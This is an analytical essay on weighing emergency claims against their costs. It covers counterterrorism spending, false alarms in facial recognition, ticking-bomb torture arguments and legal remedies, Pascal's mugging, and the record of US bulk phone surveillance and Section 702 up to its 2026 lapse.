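Defenders of the spending can reply that attacks are rare because of it. The calculation allows for this by estimating what would have happened without the money, but nobody can observe that. Mueller and Stewart base their argument on what is known about the plots. Passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street pedlar reported the smoking car in Times Square. They add that the spending would have to prevent 3,000 deaths a year to bring the risk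 down from a level that regulators usually consider unacceptable, and that the toll would have been far below that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 2001 had succeeded.

The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, estimated that American counterterrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to break even, valuing each life at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. Since 2001, Islamist terrorists had killed about five people a year in the United States, and far-right and racist terrorists seven or eight. The spending would therefore have to be stopping more than 99% of the deaths that terrorists would otherwise cause, which is hard to believe of any security programme.

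The bottom rows of the table are harder for the critics to answer, since a nuclear attack once in thirty years would justify all the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should pay for measures against nuclear bombs, and that most of the money went on protection against much smaller attacks. In terms of the rule, the storyteller takes L from one emergency and C from a measure aimed at another. Similarly, Mueller and Stewart accept that the loss would run to trillions if an attack provoked another war as expensive as the one in Iraq, but they think the remedy is to restrain the reaction. This is less convincing, because the officials who buy the scanners do not control how a future president responds.

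Total spending can also hide individual measures that are worth the money. Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and air marshals about $180 million, although the same hijacking scenario can be used to argue for both.

Officials had few such figures. Mueller and Stewart looked for the Department of Homeland Security's estimates of how likely an attack was and found only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent". Insurers did price the risk. By 2009, the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of less than one in 30,000. Insurers probably believed the risk was higher than that, though, since Congress had agreed to bear part of their losses.

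The department scored potential targets, but it added the likelihood of an attack to the other factors when it should have multiplied by it. A target could earn up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. So a dam that terrorists would never attack could score 80, when multiplying would have given it zero. A nightclub with 30 points for consequences and the maximum 20 for likelihood scored only 50.

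The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, explains why politicians rarely ask for the calculation. A politician who votes for more security can cite the absence of attacks as proof that it works, and any attack as proof that the country needs more. A politician who votes for less will be blamed for the next attack, however unlikely it was that the money would have stopped it.

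### One face among a million

When the measure is a search, a listener also needs the base rate of the thing sought. Live facial recognition is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist as they pass. Suppose that a million people walk past and exactly one of them is on the list. The number of false alarms for each true match is

(innocent faces × false alarm rate) ÷ (sought faces × chance of recognising one)

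If facial recognition software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, the vendor can truthfully call it 99.9% accurate on innocent people. But if police scan a million people to find one wanted person, the software will wrongly flag about a thousand, even if it never misses that person.

Police now report much lower error rates. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, a million passers-by would produce about three false alarms alongside the one true match, so about three in four alerts would still be wrong.

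In practice, though, most of the alerts that police act on are right, because the people they want are much more common than one in a million. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the cameras in the year to September 2025. In Western Australia, a five-month trial that ended in October 2026 scanned 1,380,882 faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports 292 alerts, nine of them wrong.

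Police there reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine mistaken alerts divided by all 1.38 million faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputed that calculation. Dividing the nine mistakes by the 292 alerts gives 3.08%. Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that the cameras will wrongly pick out a passer-by. The second is the chance that an officer responding to an alert will approach the wrong person, about one in 32, and it depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there had been only one instead of 283, the same nine mistakes would have made up nine of the ten alerts.

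The software compares every face with every entry on the watchlist, so a longer list produces more false alarms, and a list cut down to one dangerous fugitive would produce fewer than these rates suggest. The figures also leave out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. To estimate how many were missed, testers have to put known faces in the crowd and see how many the system finds.

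### What the ticking-bomb case takes for granted

In the ticking-bomb story, the police have already found the right person among a million. *Heaven*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, lists what real interrogators would have to be sure of. They would need to be certain about the bomb, the captive and the method, and also that the practice will stay confined to cases like this one and not spread through the institutions that carry it out. These certainties cover every symbol in the rule except the loss. If the captive is the right one and the bomb is real, p equals 1. If the method is reliable and there is no alternative, d equals 1. If the practice never spreads, C stays close to the suffering of one guilty man.

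Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, describes two ways that imagined emergencies distort real ones. Idealisation adds helpful features that real cases lack, such as a prompt and accurate confession. Abstraction removes awkward features that real cases have, above all the permanent organisation of trained torturers. In the 1970s Shue accepted that torture might be permissible in such an imagined case, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban later found four possible meanings in that remark and thought the best was the one about keeping some acts unthinkable.

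Uncertainty changes the case even before anyone builds an institution. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that interrogators have the right captive half the time, and that one time in five, torturing the right captive gets a true answer they could not have got otherwise. They would then torture ten people for every bomb they found, and five of the ten would know nothing. A person might still accept that if the bomb were nuclear, but it is a different choice from the one in the original story.

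Dershowitz thinks that ticking-bomb emergencies do occur, but he agrees that people misuse them. In *Tortured Reasoning* (2004), he recalls visiting Israel in the late 1980s and criticising the security service for methods such as hooding suspects and shaking them violently. Israelis of all political views responded by citing the ticking bomb. He concluded that people were using an extraordinarily rare situation to justify a routine system of coercion. He asked why, if the ticking bomb was the reason for allowing these methods, they were not allowed only when there was one, and only after interrogators had convinced a judge.

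Shue's objections do not apply to philosophers who use the case only to test a principle. *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of Uwe Steinhoff's book of the same name, explains that Steinhoff uses extravagant hypotheticals to argue against absolutism about acts, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the circumstances. The case can serve that purpose however rare it is.

McMahan offers an example that removes the doubt about the captive. A government agent on a small island is torturing a prisoner with a device that causes crippling pain from a distance without injury. The prisoner's friends are on the shore a hundred yards away with rifles and a device of their own, and it will take them an hour to get a boat. They can let the torture go on, shoot the agent, or disable him with pain until they arrive. Most people think they may shoot him, and he would presumably rather suffer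 for an hour than die, so McMahan concludes that they must use the device. The friends can see that the agent is to blame, and they do not need any information from him.

If that is right, the moral ban on torture has exceptions, and opponents who deny it will lose arguments they could win. McMahan thinks they should concede the point and explain why it matters so little for law. He opposes legal torture because torturers have almost always targeted innocent people or pursued unjust ends, so legal permission would mostly help the wrong people. The only exception he allows is for people who freely consent, such as soldiers training to resist interrogation. The thought experiment therefore establishes what to do when p and d are both 1. A legislature is never in that position, because it writes rules for people who will believe, but not know, that they are in it.

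### Three ways to provide for a rare emergency

Legislators can still provide for real emergencies, and Israel considered three ways of doing so within about a dozen years. In 1987 the government set up the Landau Commission to examine its security service's interrogations. The commission rejected both a "twilight zone" outside the law and the hypocrisy of banning a practice while ignoring its use. It wanted the law to cover what interrogators did, and relied on the criminal defence of necessity, which excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a worse harm.

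Dershowitz considered this the most lawless doctrine the commission could have chosen. The Israeli provision covered harm to a person's "honour or property" as well as to life, and it turned on what the accused reasonably believed. He asked whether Palestinian stone-throwers could plead it too. The defence was meant for one-off predicaments, but the security service was using it for a long-term policy. The commission also refused to extend it to interrogators who had lied in court about their methods, although the interrogators had thought the lies just as necessary.

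The public can read an exception written into law and argue about it beforehand. Such an exception can also turn a bad measure into a good one. Suppose the police would get a specific warning about half of the bombers in the railway example, and such warnings covered ten days a year. Searching bags only on those days would cost about $1.1 million and bring half of the original benefit, or $2.5 million. Searching all year lost money, but these searches would be worth more than they cost, because requiring a warning raises p on the days when they happen. If officials stretched the definition of a warning to cover more than 22 days without catching anyone extra, the measure would lose money again.

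Under Dershowitz's proposed torture warrant, a judge would have to approve each case in advance, as judges approve searches, and would have to take responsibility for refusing as well. He argued that interrogators were torturing people anyway, so the choice was between torture with accountability and torture without it. His argument depends on warrants replacing secret torture rather than adding to it, and he had no evidence from a country that had tried them. A judge with an hour to decide would also have to rely on what the interrogators said about the prisoner. *Heaven* cites a deeper objection by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that a legal system which authorises torture corrupts itself. Even Steinhoff, who thinks that torture is sometimes justified, opposes warrants for it.

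Warrants make more sense for less extreme powers. A search of someone's phone does not corrupt a legal system, and a judge can often get enough evidence to check the claim. If there is no time, officials can act first and bring the case to a judge within a day or two. This review works only if the judge also sees the searches that found nothing, because the successful ones don't show how many people were wrongly suspected.

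In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court prohibited many interrogation methods, but left open the possibility of a necessity defense at trial for an interrogator who honestly believed that such methods were the only way to save lives. Dershowitz thought this unfair to interrogators, who would have to guess what a court would later decide.

The law professor Oren Gross regards that uncertainty as an advantage. His paper *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) describes two usual approaches to emergencies. One keeps ordinary law in force, which he considers open to the charge of hypocrisy, and the other adjusts the law to accommodate the crisis. Accommodation assumes that a country can keep emergencies separate from normal life. Gross doubts this, because people get used to emergency powers, each new crisis seems to require stronger ones, and courts go on citing the precedents. He proposes an "extra-legal measures"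 model, which leaves the law unchanged. An official who believes that a catastrophe requires breaking the law may do so but must admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to approve the act or hold the official to account. Not knowing what the public will decide should make officials hesitate unless they are nearly certain.

Gross's proposal relies on officials to admit that they broke the law, but those who did so in secret have strong reasons to keep it secret. A frightened public might approve almost anything done to people it dislikes. McMahan also wants an absolute legal ban on torture but is less lenient than Gross toward officials who break it. He leans against a necessity defence and suggests that even a torturer who saved a city should hope for at most an excuse or a light sentence.

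The right design depends mostly on how grave the act is and how much time there is. Forbidding an act but allowing it to be excused afterwards suits acts that are terrible and almost never needed, such as torture. For intrusive but ordinary powers, a warrant is better when there is an hour to apply for one. A written exception is needed when emergencies are frequent enough to describe in advance but too fast for a judge to rule on first. The EU combines a written exception with prior approval in its rules on police use of facial recognition.

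### When a small chance should decide

The rule can also justify an expensive measure when p is tiny, if L is large enough. In several situations, people who rely on experience will set p or L too low.

A worst case can be a good reason to act when nobody could undo the loss. Suppose a government can take a permanent step now that is equally likely to prove harmless and bring $100 million or prove harmful and cost $80 million. The average gain is $10 million, so the step appears to be worth taking. But suppose a year's study would show which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the gain in the harmless case to $95 million. If the government waits, it will go ahead only in the harmless case, for an average gain of $47.5 million. Waiting is much more valuable because the government can learn the outcome before committing itself. This advantage would be far smaller if the government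 could reverse the step cheaply.

Deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the odds, often strengthens the case for acting too. Suppose they consider it equally plausible that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The rule should use the average of the two chances, which is about one in two thousand, rather than a compromise such as one in ten thousand. The higher estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so someone who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that the higher estimate is wrong, not just that it is only one opinion.

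The absence of past disasters is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. No terrorist set off a nuclear bomb between 1945 and 2001. If the true rate had been one attack every thirty years, the break-even rate in Mueller and Stewart's table, there would still have been a 15% chance of going 56 years without one. The record makes that rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out takes other evidence, such as how hard it is to steal or make the material for a bomb.

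The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the American government, reported in 2004 that the most important failure had been one of imagination. Parts of the idea had been known for years. In 1994 hijackers had seized an Air France jet in Algiers, perhaps meaning to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 police in the Philippines had learned of talk about flying a plane into CIA headquarters. But nobody had worked out systematically how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon and what the warning signs would be, so in practice officials had treated the probability of such an attack as zero without discussing it.

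The best argument for emergency scenarios is that somebody has to think of an event before anyone can estimate its chances, and a story is a good way of thinking of it. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to routinely imagine surprise attacks, list the signs that would precede the most dangerous ones, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. Most of these steps cost little, so they can be justified even if an attack is unlikely. Mueller and Stewart point out that the commission also asked the government to assess the risks and cost-effectiveness of its security measures. The government followed this advice less eagerly than the advice on surprise attacks.

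### Where a small chance should not decide

If a large enough L can outweigh any p, a speaker can win every argument by making the disaster bigger. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave it in 2007. In a version the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal does not believe him, and the mugger asks how sure he is. If Pascal says the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is one in a trillion, the mugger promises something worth ten trillion wallets, and by the rule Pascal should hand over his wallet.

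Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should not pay the mugger, but there is less agreement on why. Some philosophers would ignore all probabilities below a certain level, although any particular level seems arbitrary, and enough small risks can add up to a large one. Others would limit how much any outcome can count. The most useful answer for public debate is that the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise should fall as the promise grows. The mugger can easily add zeros, so a bigger promise is less believable, and it may become less believable faster than it gets bigger. Another problem with the mugger's argument is that Pascal can just as easily imagine a stranger who will punish him for paying.

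A serious warning differs from a mugging in the evidence for p, not in its size. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If such an impact killed a billion people, the average would be 2,000 deaths a year, and a programme that could prevent one impact in ten would save an average of 200 lives a year. The United States began searching for these asteroids in the 1990s for a few million dollars a year, which was a bargain. The estimate of p comes from craters and telescopes, and it would be the same if the asteroid threatened only a thousand people. A listener can test any catastrophic scenario by asking what evidence supports p apart from how terrible L would be.

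The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn worst cases into policy. The mild form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This conflicts very little with the decision rule. Stronger forms require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, objects that this kind of thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but a country that does not build one might run short of electricity and collapse.

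Sunstein's point that precautions have their own hazards leads to the same objection, since a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid both an activity and the ban on it. He was still willing to consider choosing the option with the least bad worst case when nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe. But this helps only when one option's worst case is clearly less bad, and a skilled storyteller can usually describe a catastrophe that could follow from the other option.

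A break-even calculation can leave out harm that a precaution causes, as airport security shows. Longer queues and higher costs lead some people to drive short distances instead of flying, which causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States, according to one estimate that Mueller and Stewart cite. They value those deaths at $3.2 billion a year but did not include them in the $75 billion in their break-even calculation.

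## Terror plots and American surveillance since 2001

Americans could not judge the burden of the largest surveillance programme to follow the attacks of 11 September 2001 as they could judge an airport queue, because the government kept the programme's workings secret for almost twelve years. When a leak exposed it in 2013, officials defended it with a count of foiled plots. Investigators with access to the classified files then checked that count, which rarely happens with emergency claims.

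### From the attacks to everyone's phone records

The Justice Department had a draft of new powers ready for Congress within about a week of the 11 September attacks. Letters containing anthrax reached the Capitol while members were debating the bill, which became the USA PATRIOT Act. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, though many members had little time to read the final text. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. Congress set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, so that later members would have to vote on them again.

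Since 1998 the FBI had been able to get records from airlines, hotels, car-hire firms and storage companies if it had specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. It applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things" held by anybody, and dropped the need for facts about the person. The FBI only had to say that it wanted the items for an investigation into terrorism or spying. Critics at the time worried mostly about library records.

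The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had started collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court to approve the collection under Section 215, which by then required records to be "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that every American's records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find the few that mattered. The judges accepted this argument and renewed the orders about every ninety days. Almost nobody outside the government knew of this reading of the law until 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an order that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a branch of the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records every day. Three months earlier, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, had asked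 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, and Clapper had said no, "not wittingly".

The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, along with codes identifying the handsets. They did not include what people said, their names, or the location of their phones. The NSA kept them for five years. To search them, an analyst began with a "seed", a number that one of 22 senior officials had agreed was reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. The software returned every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single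 search would reach more than 420,000 numbers. In 2012 the NSA used 288 seeds.

The agency did not always follow the rule about seeds. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard. For about six months, Judge Reggie Walton required the agency to get the court's permission for each search. The public did not know about any of this at the time and so could not object.

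### The claim of more than 50 plots

On 18 June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that its programmes had helped prevent "potential terrorist events over 50 times since 9/11". The next day President Obama said in Berlin that at least 50 threats had been averted. In late July, about five weeks after Alexander's testimony, the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told the House that the programmes had stopped 54 attacks. This was a stronger claim than Alexander's, which was that they had helped prevent potential events.

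Alexander's total of 54 cases also combined two programmes, the phone records and interception under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each. Section 702 had contributed to nearly all of the 54 cases, but the leak had caused an outcry mainly about the phone records.

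By the NSA's own breakdown, 42 of the 54 cases were plots and the other 12 were offences such as raising money for terrorists. Only 13 had any link to the United States, while 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. Patrick Leahy, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, read the classified list and said in July that it did not show that the phone records had helped to thwart dozens of plots, or even several. The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, could point to one case that came close to depending on the records. In October Alexander agreed with Leahy that not all of the 54 were plots and that only 13 had an American connection.

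The one case involved Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who, with three other men, sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Nobody accused him of planning an attack. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2020 but ruled that the bulk collection of phone records had broken the law. The judges, who had read the secret file, added that it contradicted any impression from officials' public statements that the records mattered to the case.

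Officials also cited Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA got the lead from an e-mail he sent to an al-Qaeda address in Pakistan that it was monitoring under Section 702. Investigators used the phone records afterwards, which gave them a number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

The oversight board reported on the phone records in January 2014, after studying twelve cases that the government put forward as successes. It had not found a "single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In one case, Moalin's, the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In the other cases, the records had mostly added detail about people investigators were already watching, or shown that a foreign plot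 had no American contacts. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

A separate group appointed by Obama came to much the same view in December 2013. Its five members included Sunstein, whose work on probability neglect is discussed above, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. They wrote that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have got what they needed with ordinary court orders to the phone companies. The companies kept the records for their own purposes, so the programme's only benefit was whatever the NSA gained by having a copy of everything in advance.

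Researchers at the New America Foundation, a think tank, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with jihadist terrorism since 2001. Most of the cases they could trace began with informants, tips from families and communities, or ordinary police work. The phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, and Section 702 surveillance played one in 4.4%. Both figures could be too low because they come from public documents, which may leave out secret surveillance.

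### The dissenters and the hijacker in San Diego

Two members of the oversight board, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the majority about the law and about the programme's value. Brand argued that nobody should judge a preventive tool only by whether it had already stopped an unknown attack, and that it might prove its worth over a longer period. Cook thought the majority had undervalued other uses of the records, such as quickly ruling out an American connection to a plot abroad so that agents could work on something else.

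The arithmetic gives Brand's argument some support. If the records were decisive about once every ten years, there would have been an even chance of seeing no such case in the seven years between the court's approval and Snowden's leak. The absence of such a case is much harder to reconcile with the records being decisive every year, which is what the public would have taken "over 50 times since 9/11" to mean.

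The programme's defenders used the September 11 attacks as their own emergency scenario. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, lived in San Diego in early 2000 and telephoned a house in Yemen that the NSA was monitoring. The agency heard the calls but did not realise that they came from the United States. Officials said it would have known with a store of American phone records. Morell, who had helped to write the sceptical report for Obama, used the same example in the *Washington Post* a few days after the report came out, and argued that the programme "needs to be successful only once to be invaluable".

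The board's majority answered that the CIA already knew Mihdhar was a suspected terrorist with an American visa, and that the main failure was not passing this on properly. The majority also said that the government knew the number in Yemen, so it could have asked American phone companies which of their customers had been calling it, without collecting everybody's records. Mihdhar's case therefore supports quick access to phone records, which few people opposed, better than it supports collecting all of them. Morell's "only once" argument also leaves out how likely that one success is, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

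### A smaller programme with the same problem

Section 215 expired at midnight on 31 May 2015, after the Senate failed to agree on a replacement. Two days later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the power but ended bulk collection. Phone companies now kept the records. The NSA sent them a number that the court had approved, and they returned its contacts and the contacts of those contacts. Even so, 40 targets in 2017 produced 534 million records, many of them duplicates.

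In 2018 the NSA discovered that companies had been sending it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate them from the rest, so it deleted all the records the programme had collected since 2015. It shut the programme down in early 2019, but that August the Trump administration asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, in case the programme became useful later.

The oversight board's review, published in February 2020, found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them contained information that the FBI did not already have, and one of those led the FBI to open an investigation. These figures are about as close as the public has come to a measure of a surveillance programme's counterfactual benefit. They cover only the narrower successor programme, but the original had given the same kind of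 information to the same agencies. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a bill to extend it, and this lapse lasted much longer than the previous one of two days.

### Powers that did find plots

The five oversight board members who had split over the phone records examined Section 702 in July 2014 and reached a different conclusion, finding it valuable. In about thirty of the cases they reviewed, information from Section 702 first identified an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about twenty more it helped an existing investigation. They counted well over a hundred arrests. About forty of the cases were entirely foreign, and about fifteen had some connection to the United States.

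The board's willingness to report success when it saw it makes its finding on phone records more credible. The two programmes may have performed so differently because of what they collected. Interception under Section 702 lets analysts read what suspects abroad are writing to each other, which the government often has no other quick way to learn. A list of calls reveals much less, and the FBI could already get one by asking.

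British evidence makes it harder to dismiss bulk collection altogether. In 2016 the government asked David Anderson, a lawyer who served as independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the intelligence agencies needed the bulk powers in a bill then before Parliament. His security-cleared team reviewed about sixty case studies and many internal documents. Anderson concluded that the agencies had a proven case for intercepting communications in bulk, a method they had used against terrorists, spies, hackers and people who sexually abuse children. He reached the same conclusion about collecting call records in bulk, which he thought had almost certainly saved lives.

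Anderson's view of call records is hard to reconcile with the American board's. The British agencies supplied his case studies and had reason to choose good ones, but the NSA also chose its own examples, and most of them did not hold up. The two views probably differ partly because they rest on different tests. The American board asked whether the records had changed how a case ended, while Anderson asked whether another method would have worked. He often found that one could have, but more slowly, at greater risk to agents, or with more intrusion into the lives of people who turned out to be innocent. Speed and safety are real benefits, but they are not what politicians mean when they say that a programme stopped an attack.

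### What an attack does to public support

Surveys suggest that support for such powers rises after attacks and then declines. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 35% disagreed. By 2011, 40% agreed and 54% disagreed. The share who thought anti-terrorism policy had not gone far enough to protect the country rose from 35% in July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's leak, to 56% in December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino.

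Polls like these can't separate the effect of an attack from everything else that happened between them. Amélie Godefroidt pooled 325 studies, with more than 400,000 respondents, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023). Terrorism was associated with slightly more hostility to outsiders, more conservative views and more support for leaders, with correlations of roughly 0.1. If half of people supported some measure, a correlation of that size would mean about 55% support among those affected by terrorism and 45% among the rest. The results varied a lot between studies, and the effects were larger for Islamist attacks than for others.

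Some of the better studies use attacks that happened during a survey, because people interviewed before the attack make a natural comparison group for those interviewed after it. Henning Finseraas and Ola Listhaug did this with the November 2008 attack by gunmen in Mumbai, which took place during a large European survey. Western Europeans interviewed afterwards were more afraid of an attack in their own country, but there was little sign that they wanted harsher treatment of suspects. The survey had no questions about surveillance, and an attack in Europe might well have a larger effect than one as far away as Mumbai.

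Opinion about surveillance seems to depend at least as much on who is in charge of it as on terrorist attacks. In January 2006, under Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats told Pew they found the NSA's secret monitoring acceptable. In June 2013, under Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats did. The two questions described somewhat different programmes, but neither that difference nor any attack easily explains why the parties moved in opposite directions. The parties also moved in opposite directions on Section 702 thirteen years later.

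### Why supporters wanted Section 702 renewed in 2026

Congress had renewed Section 702 before each expiry date, and the next was in April 2026. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) collected quotations and statistics in support of renewal. Its best-known example was a plot to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna in August 2024, which the administration said the power had helped to thwart. Austrian police made arrests before the first show, and the organisers cancelled all three. The collection also included the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022 and warnings that the football World Cup was about to begin in American cities. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". Klein (2026), a supporter, had told senators in January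 that letting it expire would be "an unparalleled strategic blunder".

Vienna is much better evidence than the fifty plots were. An attack was being prepared, and American intelligence reached the Austrians. But the public cannot judge whether anyone would have caught the suspects without Section 702. Former officials have a reason for saying so little. George Barnes, once the NSA's deputy director, told CyberScoop for *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) that publishing such examples shows adversaries what the agency can do. The administration released the concert example only shortly before the April deadline, and members of both parties complained that it had kept quiet for too long.

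Supporters also relied on a statistic from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, that Section 702 had contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The figure reflects analysts' constant use of the material, but it doesn't measure how many of those articles they could have written without it. On 6 June, six days before the power was due to expire, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration for a list of the targets that the country might lose and of other ways to watch them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). That information would come closer to measuring what the power adds.

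Few of the critics disputed the foreign successes. Wyden, who had been on the Intelligence Committee since Congress wrote the law, called it "undeniably a useful tool" in a speech that his office published as *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA* (2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a leading critic, told senators in January that there would be little to debate if the government used the power only on hostile foreigners (Goitein, 2026). The dispute was about Americans' messages. When a target abroad writes to someone in Ohio, the government keeps the message, and the FBI can later search the collection for that person without a warrant.

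The concert plot therefore supported having Section 702 but was a poor argument against the warrant that critics wanted for searches aimed at Americans. The suspects in Austria were foreigners abroad, and the government could have kept watching them without a warrant under either side's bill. A relevant example is the intelligence office's claim that approved searches for Americans gave diplomats critical information about hostages before negotiations for their release. In 2023 the oversight board reviewed such searches and found that the agencies had not shown them to have "nearly as significant value" as the programme as a whole, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026).

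How much the searches intrude on Americans' privacy is also disputed. CyberScoop reported that the official count of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters credit a 2024 law that tightened the rules, and say the Justice Department found fault with only 127 of 9,089 searches over one year, half of them for paperwork. Critics answer that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents pick out the people in contact with a target, and that for some time the FBI did not count using it as searching. Nobody has published a total that includes those searches.

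Klein told the Senate that there had been no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. Wyden listed searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, campaign donors and a state judge who had complained about the police. Both can be right if the agents misunderstood the rules. But Americans whose messages are read lose the same privacy whether or not the agent meant to break the rules, and Klein's statement, because it covers only intentional abuse, leaves out most of what critics were complaining about.

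An emergency exception could address much of what supporters of warrantless searches feared from a warrant requirement. The 2024 law already required a supervisor's approval before a search and waived it when there was a threat to life, and the main reform bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, also had exceptions for emergencies. Intelligence officials replied that warrants would slow down urgent investigations, which is a weak objection to a rule that exempts urgent cases. Their better argument, which got less attention, is about the early stage of an inquiry, when an agent has a name and a suspicion but not enough evidence to satisfy a judge. An exception for imminent danger doesn't help at that stage, so whether the agent should be able to search anyway is a question about routine investigations rather than emergencies.

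### The lapse

Congress put off the decision twice in April, first for ten days and then for 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Between the two delays, the House passed a three-year renewal that the Senate declined to take up. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension that would have left the law unchanged, by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and only seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The surveillance power lapsed at the end of the next day, for the first time since Congress created it.

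Surveillance continued because the law allowed court orders already in force to outlast the statute. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the surveillance court, which can approve them for up to twelve months. The court had last approved them on 17 March 2026. Companies still had to comply, and still had legal protection when they did. The court had ruled on a similar clause in 2008, when a temporary forerunner of Section 702 expired, holding that the old orders to companies remained binding.

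Six days after the 2008 expiry, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence also warned Congress in a letter that the country had already lost intelligence because companies had doubts about the law. Within about a day, officials said the companies were cooperating again.

Some of the warnings in 2026 were more careful than the slogans. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, acknowledged the theory that the court's approval would be enough, but said nobody had tested it and asked why Congress should "roll the dice" on a matter of life and death. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, wondered whether companies would feel safe without the statute. Their doubts were reasonable, although the 2008 ruling had done much to settle them. Privacy groups were already publishing rebuttals. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The FISA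 Section 702 Debate* (2026) put the claim that surveillance would "go dark" first in its list of myths.

By mid-July the urgency had gone, and members of Congress had moved on to a budget bill. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) quotes Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, describing the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". In August Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said the predicted disaster had not yet happened.

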